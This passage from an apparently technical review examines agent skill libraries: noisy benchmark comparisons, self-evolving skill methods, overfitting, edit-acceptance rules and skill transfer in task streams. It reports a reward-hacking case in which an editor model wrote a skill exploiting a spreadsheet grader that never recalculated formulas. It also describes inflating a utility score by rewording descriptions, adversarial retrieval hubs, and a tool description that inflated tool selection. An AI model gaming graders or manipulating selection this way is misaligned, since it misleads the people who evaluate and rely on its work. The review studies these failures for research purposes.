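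Zhang works out how much for a simple case. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, with or without skills, so that skills harm no task at all. The researcher runs each task three times in each condition. The chances of zero, one, two and three passes are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The two conditions tie with probability

$$\frac{1 + 9 + 9 + 1}{64} = \frac{20}{64}.$$

The other 44/64 splits evenly, so the skills condition has fewer passes on 22/64, or about 34%, of tasks. In a benchmark of 87 tasks, about 30 would look harmed and about 30 helped. Adding tasks leaves the share at 34%. Adding runs per task doesn't fix the error either if every small fall still counts as harm. With five runs per condition the share is about 38%, and it keeps rising towards half as exact ties become rarer.

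In the latest SkillsBench results, Li and colleagues list nine tasks on which the pass rate was 1.9 to 7.4 points lower with human-curated skills than without. They attribute the falls to skills that steer the agent towards a heavier method than the task needs, replace a better approach of the model's own, or commit the agent to software it can't debug. Each task has 54 runs per condition, three for each of the 18 configurations, so these are differences of one to four runs. If about half of the runs pass, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 10 points. The explanations may be right about individual transcripts, but the pass rates alone don't establish that skills did harm on any of the nine tasks.

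Large gains are a different matter. The hedge-fund task went from none of 54 runs to 37, which chance can't plausibly explain.

With a single run per condition, the number of tasks that went from pass to fail is even harder to interpret. In Zhang's example, where each task has a 50% chance of passing in either condition, a quarter of tasks would go from pass to fail if the runs were independent, none if the two runs always matched, and half if they always differed. Zhang recommends calculating a confidence interval for each task's change, then reporting the share of tasks that almost certainly got worse and the share that might have. Zhang found no study in the review that reported either share. Running the same configuration twice also helps, because it shows how many tasks flip when nothing has changed.

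## Self-evolving skills on held-out tasks

Gautam and colleagues repaired each SkillsBench skill on the same task they then used to test it. A self-evolving skill method repeats this kind of repair over many tasks and rounds. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, an editor model reads the failures and changes the skill, and a check decides whether to keep the change. The agent then uses the final skill on held-out tasks, which were not used to edit the skill. The open question is how much of the improvement on the training tasks carries over to the held-out tasks.

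Piao and colleagues tested six existing methods on six benchmarks. Every method used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), the same agent program and the same division into training, validation and test tasks, usually 40, 20 and 40. The test tasks were withheld until each method had chosen its final skill.

One of the six methods has the model write a skill once and never revise it. The other five revise it for up to 20 rounds. SkillGen contrasts successful and failed attempts, Trace2Skill merges lessons from many attempts, EvoSkill grows a folder of skills, and GEPA keeps several versions of a text and revises them. SkillOpt makes small edits to a single document and keeps only those that raise the score on validation tasks. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported that their method was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent program they tried.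 In Piao and colleagues' tests, SkillOpt was the best existing method on two of the six benchmarks.

### Training gain, test gain and retention

Piao and colleagues calculate a training gain in the same way as the test gain defined earlier, but from the training tasks. Retention is the test gain minus the training gain:

$$G_{\text{train}}(s) = 100\,[\,a_{\text{train}}(s) - a_{\text{train}}(\varnothing)\,],$$

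$$\text{Retention}(s) = G_{\text{test}}(s) - G_{\text{train}}(s).$$

On SpreadsheetBench, the agent with SkillOpt's final skill solved 67.5% of training tasks and 40.0% of test tasks, a drop of 27.5 percentage points. Without a skill, the agent solved 42.5% of training tasks and 27.5% of test tasks, so part of the drop came from the test tasks being harder. The skill's gain was 25.0 points on training tasks and 12.5 on test tasks, for a retention of −12.5 points.

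Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it has a positive training gain and negative retention. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved on their training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Retention ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points. The table shows two benchmarks on which all six methods had a training gain. Its cells are calculated from the published scores.

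| Method | SpreadsheetBench: training gain | Test gain | Retention | HealthBench: training gain | Test gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | +10.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| SkillGen | +12.5 | +5.0 | −7.5 | +6.8 | +6.9 | +0.1 |
| Trace2Skill | +12.5 | +10.0 | −2.5 | +5.6 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
| SkillOpt | +25.0 | +12.5 | −12.5 | +10.0 | +8.0 | −2.0 |
| EvoSkill | +17.5 | +2.5 | −15.0 | +9.3 | +8.5 | −0.8 |
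| GEPA | +5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 | +7.1 | +6.2 | −0.9 |

Three of the five skills with full retention came from HealthBench, where agents answer clinicians' questions. HealthBench had better retention than SpreadsheetBench even though its test questions came from medical specialties absent from training, while SpreadsheetBench's training and test tasks shared the same types of operation. Piao and colleagues consider six benchmarks too few to say why.

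The best retention, +3.4, was EvoSkill's on the clinical part of RBioBench, a set of R programming tasks. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because the skill led to only one more solved task in each set, and one task is a larger percentage of the 17 test tasks than of the 40 training tasks.

Ten of the 36 test scores were lower with the skill than without it. Only two of those ten skills had raised scores on their training tasks, so comparing training scores with and without the skill would already have given a reason not to use the other eight.

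Retention is a poor way to rank skills. SkillOpt had the largest test gain on SpreadsheetBench but one of the worst retentions. Its RBioBench skill cut the training score from 42.5% to 15.0% and the score on the omics test tasks from 43.5% to 30.4%, yet its retention was +14.4 because the training score fell further. Piao and colleagues avoid this problem by judging retention only where the training gain is positive. Using retention alone as a reward would favor low training scores. Retention is useful for showing how far a training score overstates a skill's value, which the test gain measures directly.

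### When a fix becomes a rule

Two edits from one SkillOpt run on RBioBench illustrate how the gap arises. In round 2, the editor added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist and that tables have the right number of rows and columns. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, the editor took an instruction to create a summary file when the task requires one and made it apply to every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

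The edit that scored better on the training tasks did worse on the test tasks. The training scores changed by only one and two tasks out of 40, and the test scores by four tasks gained and two lost, so chance could account for some of the difference. But the round 9 edit has an obvious way to do harm, because an agent that creates a file nobody asked for can fail a task it would otherwise have passed.

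Piao and colleagues found similar rules in other skills that transferred badly. One hard-coded the column names and output file as if every task had them, and another applied a checklist to every task without saying when it was relevant. The editor responds to a failure on one task with a fix stated more broadly than that failure can justify. These examples come from reading the skills, so they don't show how often this happens.

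### Judging a skill by reading it

If overfit rules are visible in the text, a model might spot them without running anything. Piao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate each finished skill on five questions. The most heavily weighted question was whether the skill describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. They then compared every pair of final skills on the same benchmark. The skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs (86%), and 10 of the other 18 pairs tied on the test.

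The judge's agreement with the test varied by benchmark. On SpreadsheetBench, they agreed on 13 of 21 pairs of methods. Six of those 13 pairs compare an existing method with Piao and colleagues' own method, which both the judge and the test ranked first. Among the 15 pairs of existing methods, the judge was right about seven, which is no better than guessing. On the other five benchmarks, it was wrong about only one of the 96 pairs that weren't tied. That agreement is closer than one would expect, since many of these pairs differ by a single test task and even a perfect judge should sometimes disagree with such noisy scores. The result needs repeating on new test tasks before anyone relies on it.

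The judge did much worse on individual edits. For each of 45 edits the methods proposed, it estimated the chance that the edit would fix a validation task and the chance that it would break one. Its estimates correlated at 0.39 with the real change in test score on SpreadsheetBench, and at about zero on RBioBench. It predicted that both of the edits described above would do harm. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend using the judge to rank finished skills with little compute, but running an edit before deciding whether to keep it.

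### A new skill for every task

Piao and colleagues' own method, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), avoids storing task details by not storing skills. Instead, it keeps a short guide to writing skills, with six parts: how to read a task, choose tools, write a procedure, check the result, find what went wrong, and repair the output. For each task, the model reads the guide and the task's files, then writes a skill for that task alone. The agent uses the skill once, and GSO then deletes it.

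During training, GSO learns by editing the guide. When a task fails, the model reads the log, finds the first step that went wrong, decides which part of the guide should have prevented it, and rewrites only that part. File and column names belong in the temporary skill, so details that suit only one task are discarded with that skill.

| Benchmark | No skill | Best existing method | GSO |
|---|---|---|---|
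| SpreadsheetBench | 27.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| RBioBench, clinical | 58.8% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| RBioBench, omics | 43.5% | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 17.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| HealthBench | 23.9% | 32.4% | 36.7% |
| SciVisAgentBench (scientific graphics) | 58.3% | 61.4% | 70.0% |

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, but every skill it wrote had a reuse count of zero. A measure that rewards reuse would give those skills no credit. The agent reuses the guide on every task, so a count of stored files would show one file with perfect reuse whether the guide was good or bad.

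It is unclear how much of GSO's lead comes from the guide. For each test task, GSO makes an extra model call to write the skill, checks its output, and may retry once. The other methods do none of this. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that extra attempts alone could match TroVE, so the missing comparison is an agent with no guide that also checks its work and retries. GSO's retention gives some reason to suspect that the extra steps contribute. A method that didn't overfit would have a retention near zero, but GSO's was +20.0 on SpreadsheetBench and positive on every benchmark except HealthBench, where it was −5.2. In the SkillsBench experiments, models that wrote a skill before attempting the task did worse than with no skill, although they had no trained guide. Piao and colleagues say their results show that the method works as a whole, but not which part is responsible.

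### Repairs, regressions and luck

GSO runs the old guide and the edited guide on the same validation tasks. A repair is a task that failed before the edit and passes after it, and a regression is a task that passed before and now fails. With *R* repairs and *B* regressions, GSO keeps the edit only if

$$R - 2B > 0.$$

SkillOpt would keep an edit that repairs four tasks and breaks two, because the edit raises the validation score, but GSO would not. Piao and colleagues count regressions double because a skill that fails tasks it used to solve is worse for its user than one that stays the same.

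*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts an edit only if it repairs more tasks than it breaks and the share of tasks it breaks stays under a set threshold. When several candidates qualify, it picks the one with the largest net gain. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) also picks the candidate with the largest net gain, but measures that gain on a fresh batch of tasks in each round.

These rules can lead to different decisions on the same results. In *EvoSkill v2*, Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) ran SkillBoost on 19 training tasks from τ³-bench banking, in which the agent acts as a bank's customer-service representative. They set the limit on regressions at 5% and published the scores of the candidates that SkillBoost rejected. The last three columns show the outcome of applying each rule to those scores, although SkillOpt and GSO would normally use validation tasks.

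| Candidate | Tasks passed, before and after | Repairs | Regressions | Higher score (SkillOpt) | Under 5% broken (SkillBoost) | *R* − 2*B* (GSO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first | 5 → 7 | 3 | 1 | keep | reject | +1, keep |
| Round 1, second | 5 → 9 | 5 | 1 | keep | reject | +3, keep |
| Round 3, first | 8 → 10 | 3 | 1 | keep | reject | +1, keep |
| Round 3, second | 8 → 7 | 2 | 3 | reject | reject | −4, reject |

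With 19 tasks, one regression is 5.3%, so the 5% limit allowed none. One task regressed, possibly by chance, so SkillBoost rejected a candidate that nearly doubled the number of tasks passed.

All of these rules can accept a useless edit by chance. Suppose that an edit changes nothing, and that four validation tasks are coin tosses while the rest always give the same result. A rule that requires a higher score would keep the edit about 36% of the time. GSO's rule, which counts regressions double, would keep it about 27% of the time. Over 20 rounds, that would still let in several edits that only make the text longer. *SkillSpec* (2026) deals with this in the first phase of its training by repeating the paired comparison before it accepts an edit, which takes more computation.

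Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, measured how large a gain can arise by chance. They replayed the acceptance rules of SkillOpt, GEPA and a third method, SkillAdam, on simulated candidates identical to the starting skill, estimating each task's pass rate from its past results. The replays produced apparent gains about as large as those from the real runs.

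The reason is that the method keeps the best of several noisy scores. Suppose that ten of 30 validation tasks are coin tosses and that eight candidates are identical. The highest of their eight scores is expected to be about 7 percentage points above their true average, so a method that reports this score will appear to have improved the skill.

The gains disappeared on test tasks. Across three benchmarks and two models, the agent succeeded 0.1 points more often on average with the 16 learned skills than with the starting skill, and it read about 16% more input tokens. Most of the edits added rules, about half of which told the agent to re-check its work. The agent took more turns to do this, which added to the tokens it read.

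These results seem to contradict Piao and colleagues, who found a positive test gain for 18 of the 21 skills that improved in training, but Piao and colleagues compare with no skill, while Zhou and colleagues compare with a good handwritten skill. On a benchmark of business workflows, that handwritten starting skill already scored 9 to 10 points higher than no skill. When SkillOpt and GEPA started from a three-word skill instead, they gained 18 to 19 points on this benchmark, but only reached the level of their runs from the handwritten skill. A self-evolving method may therefore recover what a competent person would have written and add little more.

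### Choosing when to stop

A method can also make all its edits and pick the best version afterwards. In *SkillEvoReg*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one SkillOpt run on SpreadsheetBench for eight epochs (passes through the training tasks) with validation-based stopping switched off. After each epoch, they tested the skill on two held-out sets of 40 tasks. Both sets required the same kinds of operations, but one used workbooks like those in training and the other used workbooks with more sheets, merged cells and links between sheets.

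| Version | Training | Validation | Test, familiar workbooks | Test, differently built workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 28.3% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Epoch 1 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| Epoch 4 | 60.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Epoch 8 | 61.7% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 37.5% |

Between epochs 4 and 8, scores on training, validation and familiar workbooks all rose, but the score on differently built workbooks fell by 9.2 points. The skill grew from 402 words and symbols at the start to 9,494, and the number of lines with words like "must", "always" or "never" rose from 4 to 78.

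The validation score was highest after epoch 1. That version also scored best on familiar workbooks, so validation worked for tasks like the validation tasks. On the other set, it scored 10.8 points below the peak, which came after epoch 4. No validation set drawn from familiar workbooks would have led to choosing epoch 4, which had one of the lowest validation scores of the run.

The evidence for a fall after epoch 4 is suggestive but not conclusive. Nie and colleagues evaluated a single run three times and used the test scores to identify the peak, so luck probably accounts for some of the peak's height. After the peak, scores fell on 13 of the 40 tasks, rose on five and stayed the same on 22.

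In a larger experiment on SpreadsheetBench, choosing the version of SkillOpt's skill with the highest validation score helped. The chosen version, from epoch 7, solved 54.75% of 200 test tasks, and the version from epoch 8 solved 47.00%. On two other benchmarks, the last version was better than the chosen one by 0.4 and 1.6 points.

Nie and colleagues also tried to prevent overfitting during the run. Their method hides random parts of the skill while the editor works, so that new rules don't depend too closely on old ones. When an edit makes the skill much more complicated, the method merges, rewrites or deletes the added rules. It also takes a task that the old skill can solve, alters it to target the new edit, and checks that the edited skill can still solve it. With all three measures, the final skill solved 59.25% of the test tasks, 12.25 points more than SkillOpt's last version, and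 was about a third as long. The lead shrinks to 3.75 points when validation picks the version for both methods. Hiding parts of the skill and limiting its growth each helped when used alone. The targeted check changed nothing in this run, so its value there is unknown.

Huang and colleagues instead accepted every edit. Their editor is a coding agent that works in one continuous session and can see all its earlier skills and the training results for each, so it can undo a bad edit later. They argue that checks on single attempts are too noisy to be worthwhile. In their tests, 7% to 53% of tasks had both passes and failures across three attempts, depending on the benchmark and the round. Every rejection by SkillOpt and SkillBoost was decided by two tasks or fewer.

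They also checked which version they would have chosen by validation. In four of their six runs, the last version had the highest validation score or tied for it. In the other two, they would have chosen an earlier version. One of these passed 111 of 312 held-out attempts, compared with 126 for the last version, and the other passed one more than the last version. Two cases are not much evidence against choosing by validation, and the larger difference is under 5 percentage points.

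Their skills overfit on SpreadsheetBench v2, a harder successor to the original benchmark. After two rounds of editing, the pass rate had risen by roughly 50 points on the training tasks but only 8 to 16 points on the validation tasks. The editor could read the correct workbooks for the training tasks, which made those tasks easy to fit. Two of its four final skills covered three template families that appeared only in training.

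Even so, those skills raised the pass rate on held-out attempts from 26% to 40%, compared with 33% for SkillOpt. The overfitting likely did little damage partly because the agent opens a skill only when its description fits the task, so a skill for bond-accounting templates stays closed during other work. A rule like "always create a summary file" can affect every task if it is in a single document that the agent always reads. The comparison doesn't show that accepting every edit caused the lead, because the editor also had three attempts per task to learn from and could run code. When all the methods were told only whether each attempt had passed, SkillOpt passed 107 held-out attempts and EvoSkill v2 passed 105.

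### Same kind of task, same flaws

In all these studies, the held-out tasks are the same type as the training tasks. Piao and colleagues train a spreadsheet skill on some spreadsheets and test it on others. Their software-repair tests use new code repositories, and their HealthBench tests use new specialties. GSO starts again from the same handwritten guide on every benchmark. A gain on these tests therefore doesn't show that the skill would help in a stream of different types of tasks.

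Held-out tasks also cannot expose a shortcut that works on them. In 92 of the 217 test questions on LiveMathBench, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, the correct option is that another option is right but a stronger result can be proven. SkillOpt's skill repeatedly steered the agent towards that option. Nie and colleagues' method merged the repeated advice, and the agent's correct answers on those questions fell from 33 of 184 attempts with the version selected by validation to 15 with the last version. The drop counts as a loss of ability on the benchmark, although much of what the agent lost may have been a habit of guessing.

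A flaw in the grader has the same effect. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 exploited the grader for SpreadsheetBench v2, which read the values saved beside each formula and never recalculated them. The editor wrote a skill telling the agent to repair the text of a formula but never to recalculate the workbook. The held-out tasks used the same grader, so the trick would have worked on them too. For the results above, Huang and colleagues used a grader that recalculates every formula.

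## Which skills carry over in a stream of tasks

In a task stream, unlike a held-out test, the library grows during the test, and for each new task the agent gets whatever skills a search of the library returns. Feng and colleagues used streams to study whether an agent should store one skill for each completed task or one for each part of it, and whether it should store skills as text or code.

### One skill per task or one per subtask

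One example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through Python. The task was to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping cart. An agent that stores one skill per task wrote a single function that finds the benches, empties the cart, puts the benches back and places the order with a valid payment card. The function kept "weightlifting bench" as its default search term. An agent that splits the task into subtasks stored three functions instead: one that logs in and fetches the cart, one that removes items that don't match a keyword, and one that places an order with a card that hasn't expired. The agent can reuse the third function on its own in a later task that only requires a valid card.

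The whole-task agent works in one growing transcript for up to 50 steps. The subtask agent has the same step limit, but a planner proposes each subtask, an executor carries it out, and a summarizer condenses the result. Both agents use the same prompt to write one skill per task or subtask, even after a failure. A text skill is a note on the procedure and its pitfalls, and a code skill is a Python function.

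Each skill also has a short description. An embedding model turns this description and the new task or subtask into lists of numbers, which a program compares to score how similar their meanings are. The score is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. The agent receives up to five skills that score above 0.30. The skills' contents do not affect the search.

Eleven models attempted 417 AppWorld tasks, 300 office tasks from OfficeBench and 92 data-analysis tasks from KramaBench. The baseline is the same agent without a library, so any benefit of splitting tasks is present with or without the library. The table gives average success rates over the 11 models.

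| Benchmark | Whole-task agent: no skills | Text | Code | Subtask agent: no skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 10.4% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| OfficeBench | 27.0% | 25.3% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 27.7% |
| KramaBench | 29.0% | 28.1% | 27.8% | 33.3% | 33.7% | 31.9% |
| Average | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Whole-task skills lowered success by 1.2 points in text and 4.1 in code, while subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points in text and 0.5 in code. These averages weight the benchmarks equally, so KramaBench's 92 tasks count as much as AppWorld's 417.

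The subtask agent used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task as the whole-task agent, depending on the model. The extra tokens don't explain the effect of its skills, because at equal compute the subtask agent still did better with skills than without, while the whole-task agent did worse with them.

### How far the averages can be trusted

The 95% confidence interval around each overall average is about two points either way. For the subtask agent, the interval with text skills (24.5% to 28.8%) overlaps the interval without skills (22.7% to 27.0%). Only one of the four effects, the loss from whole-task code, is large enough that the intervals don't overlap. But both arms ran the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise than comparing these intervals.

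Feng and colleagues' rerun with reshuffled tasks, which covered all the conditions for four of the models, gives better evidence that the small effects are real:

| Skills | Change in success, original order | Change in success, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task, text | −1.3 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Whole-task, code | −8.6 pp | −6.9 pp |
| Subtask, text | +3.8 pp | +3.6 pp |
| Subtask, code | +2.0 pp | +2.5 pp |

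The results for a single model on a single benchmark are less stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two runs. Subtask text skills, the best condition on average, raised success in 20 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in 12. The largest gain and the largest loss were both on OfficeBench, where Nemotron-Super-120B gained 10.4 points and Gemma-3-27B lost 5.0.

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounts for nearly half of the loss from whole-task code. Without it, the average loss would be about 2.5 points instead of 4.1. The model fell from 27.3% to 1.0% on AppWorld and from 32.3% to 5.0% on OfficeBench. In 69% of the AppWorld tasks it stopped within two steps, because it called the stored function once and treated the task as done. With subtask functions, it stopped this early in 0.2% of tasks.

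Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model in the study, differed from the average. Whole-task skills lowered its score by 5.2 points in text and 6.5 in code. Subtask skills raised it by 0.4 points in text and 2.6 in code, so code was the better format for them. Its largest gain was on AppWorld, where subtask code skills raised its score from 68.3% to 77.5%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. The same kind of skill lowered its KramaBench score by 2.8 points. Feng and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's strength and the gap between text and code.

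The models with adjustable reasoning ran with it off or at a low setting, which limits how far the results apply to agents that reason at length before acting. In every condition, about three quarters or more of the skills came from tasks the agent had failed. Voyager and *MUSE-Autoskill* check skills before relying on them, and a library built that way might do better than the libraries tested here.

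### Giving one agent the other's library

To check that the skills caused the difference, Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent, running on Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, the library that the subtask agent had built up to that point in the stream. The agent received about as many skills per task as before, but its success rate was 9.9 points higher than with its own library. On AppWorld it scored 12.4 points higher than with no skills, while on the other two benchmarks it only returned to its score without skills.

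So smaller skills helped even an agent that doesn't split its work. The size of the gain is less certain, because GPT-OSS-120B's performance had collapsed with whole-task functions, and the 9.9 points include its recovery from that collapse.

### Scoring a skill from its description

Feng and colleagues then looked for a way to predict, without running any tasks, which skills transfer. Their utility score is the product of two quantities, both calculated from the similarities $c_1, \dots, c_N$, where $c_j$ is the similarity between a skill's description and the instructions of task *j* in the benchmark's *N* tasks.

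Specificity is the chance that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks are to each other:

$$\text{specificity}(s) = \Pr\big[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i, t_k)\big].$$

Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over the tasks:

$$\text{abstractness}(s) = \frac{\exp H(\text{softmax}(c/\tau))}{N}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and *H* is the entropy of those shares. The numerator acts as the effective number of tasks the skill matches. It is near 1 if one task dominates and equals *N* if all the similarities are the same.

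Take a benchmark of four tasks whose six pairs have similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three invented skills:

| Description | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the weightlifting benches in the cart | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Place an order with a valid card | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
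| Work carefully | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The bench skill is closer to its nearest task than any two tasks are to each other, so it scores well on specificity, but it scores poorly on abstractness because nearly all its relevance is to that one task. "Work carefully" gets the full abstractness score because it is equally far from every task, and only the specificity term lowers its score. The card skill scores well on both.

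The formula doesn't exclude the task a skill came from, so a skill can score high on specificity by resembling that task. It also requires the instructions for future tasks, which an agent in a real stream doesn't have. The agent could use instructions from past tasks instead if the work doesn't change much.

In Feng and colleagues' results, subtask skills had higher utility than whole-task skills almost everywhere, and text skills had higher utility than code skills on every benchmark. Success rates followed the same order. But the utility score isn't based on a skill's contents. It can differ between a note and a function only because the model words their descriptions differently, so it can't show whether a function leads the agent to call it and then stop.

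### Why the correlation looks so strong

Feng and colleagues scored each task by the average utility of the skills the agent had retrieved for it, then sorted the tasks by score into equal bins. Across ten bins, the correlation between utility and success was 0.98 for the whole-task agent and 0.95 for the subtask agent. From the lowest bin to the highest, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent.

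These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, so the correlation would be 1 even if success rose by only a tenth of a point from each bin to the next. Each bin also averages up to about 1,800 attempts, which removes nearly all the luck in individual tasks. If success rises evenly across bins, the correlation between utility and success on single attempts is below 0.1 for both agents. The score can therefore help compare large groups of skills, but it is of very little use for predicting whether a particular task will succeed.

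Coarse bins also can't show whether the formula is right. With five bins, the sum and the product of specificity and abstractness each gave a correlation of 1.00.

The rise in success with utility may partly reflect the mix of benchmarks. Skills retrieved on KramaBench had an average utility of 0.32 to 0.36, compared with about 0.25 on AppWorld, and agents also succeeded far more often on KramaBench. Bins that pool the benchmarks would therefore show a rise even if utility made no difference within either one. Feng and colleagues report that utility still predicted success within a single difficulty level of a benchmark, which would rule out most of this effect. When they recalculated the score with an embedding model not used for retrieval, the correlation stayed at 0.95 for the subtask agent and fell to 0.79 for the whole-task agent.

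### Half a library at a time

To test whether high-utility skills cause success or only correlate with it, Feng and colleagues split each library at its median utility, stopped the agent from adding new skills, and ran the same tasks once with each half. All runs used the whole-task agent, with Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the agent received the same number of skills per task from either half. The last column is the agent's average score without skills, calculated from the main results for the same two models.

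| Benchmark | Library | High-utility half | Low-utility half | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Whole-task | 15.4% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| AppWorld | Subtask | 30.5% | 29.6% | 17.4% |
| OfficeBench | Whole-task | 30.3% | 26.0% | 37.7% |
| OfficeBench | Subtask | 34.0% | 31.5% | 37.7% |
| KramaBench | Whole-task | 38.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| KramaBench | Subtask | 46.7% | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons. If the score were useless and the comparisons independent, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of this. The differences average 3.6 points for whole-task libraries and 1.4 for subtask libraries. Only the 5.2-point difference on AppWorld has confidence intervals that don't overlap.

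On every benchmark, the agent did worse with the better half of a whole-task library than with no skills. On AppWorld, even the worse half of the subtask library beat having no skills by 12 points. Whether the skills came from whole tasks or subtasks mattered much more than which half they were in. Using the score to discard the worse half of a harmful library can still leave a harmful one, so the score can't replace a comparison with no skills.

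The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the description. A model that wrote a clear, general description probably wrote a clear, general procedure too, so the split varies both at once. A sharper test would swap or rewrite the descriptions and leave the contents unchanged.

### Transfer density

To check the score against what happened in the streams, Feng and colleagues split each stream into 50 consecutive bins, which gives 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later bin. Transfer density is the share of those pairs in which the agent retrieved, in the later bin, at least one skill it had written in the earlier one. The subtask agent had a higher transfer density on all three benchmarks.

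The subtask agent has more chances to reuse a skill, because it stores more skills and searches the library before every subtask, while the whole-task agent searches only once per task. Feng and colleagues corrected for the number of skills, but not for the extra searches, by counting the later bins in which each skill was retrieved. On KramaBench, a subtask skill was retrieved in an average of 3.2 later bins and a whole-task skill in 1.4. The gaps were much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

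Transfer density measures retrieval rather than use, because the system automatically inserts the top matches into the agent's context and the agent may ignore them. The utility score relies on the same similarities as the retriever, so some agreement between the two is built in. Retrieval is also a weak indicator of benefit. Agents retrieved code skills at least as often as text skills in five of six comparisons, yet gained less from them. For this reason, Feng and colleagues rank libraries by utility instead of raw reuse counts.

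Other studies distinguish more directly between retrieving a skill and benefiting from it. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), an agent solved 81.4% of 199 tasks with no skill, 83.4% with the right skill and 78.4% with the wrong skill that a text search ranked highest. That drop wasn't statistically significant, so the wrong skill may have been harmless, but counting retrievals would still score it as a success. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), the share of Gemini's skill uses that matched the annotated skill for the task fell from 16.9% to 0.7%, while its success rate stayed between 36% and 39%.

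In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents looked up live economic data. On 150 tasks from the same families as the stored skills, retrieving a small set of skills raised the success rate from 44.0% to 48.0%. On 210 tasks from other families, it lowered the rate from 16.7% to 14.3%. Across all 360 tasks, the rate was 28.3% with retrieved skills and 28.1% without. Whether a stream shows a gain or a loss therefore depends on its share of familiar tasks.

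### What would happen if an agent optimized the score

Feng and colleagues offer the utility score as a diagnostic and don't train on it. If the score were a target, an agent could raise it by editing descriptions alone, without improving any skill. In the invented example, suppose the agent relabels the bench function as "Place an order with a valid card". Its utility rises from 0.26 to 0.74, but the function still puts only benches in the cart. The retriever then finds it more often, so transfer density would probably rise too. The function would also take up one of the five places that a better skill could have had.

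This kind of mismatch appeared without any pressure to produce it. After the weightlifting task, the subtask agent stored a text skill described as "Complete a task by placing an order for items in Amazon cart". The description would probably match many shopping tasks, but the skill's entire procedure is to call the function that declares the task finished.

Search systems are already prone to this problem. *HypRAG* (2026) explains that texts near the center of an embedding space are close to everything, so searches return them whatever the query. Attackers can also create such items deliberately. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 100 sample queries to alter an image, which then became the top match for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other queries. The most popular unaltered image was the top match for 102. An agent would find this harder,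 because it would have to find suitable words rather than adjust an image directly. The score's specificity term gives little protection, because a description only has to be as close to one task as typical tasks are to each other.

The wording of a tool's description can also affect how often an agent calls it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) added a sentence to one tool's description claiming that it was the most effective tool and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence. Counting calls instead of retrievals would therefore not remove the effect of wording.

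Two alternatives use more information than the description. *SkillEval* (2026) scores the whole skill document and reports a strong correlation between that score and gains in pass rate. Such a score would catch the empty ordering note, though a model can learn to write documents that look good. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) predicts a skill's gain from past pairs of runs with and without it. Rewording a description raises that estimate only if the agent does better in the runs, but the method requires doing those runs. Most of the benefit came from learning which kinds of tasks should receive a skill, and prediction was weaker for individual tasks of the same kind.

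### Skills from another task, on newer models

In robot tests in September 2026, newer models received a single skill from a different task. The tests used RoboSkill, a system in which an agent explores a task, saves text guidance and code from its successful attempts, and reuses them later. Each agent tried the ten simulated tasks in the LIBERO-10 benchmark from five starting positions, with up to four hours for each. The table gives the share of these 50 trials in which the agent succeeded before its first reset.

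| Agent | Success, no skill | Success, other task's skill | Average time, no skill | Average time, other task's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 44% | 86.0 min | 66.3 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 56% | 77.0 min | 43.5 min |

Sol had seven more successes out of 50 and Opus had two fewer, so chance could explain either change. Both agents were faster, by 23% and 44%, but the average time includes failed trials, so some of the time saved may come from agents giving up earlier.

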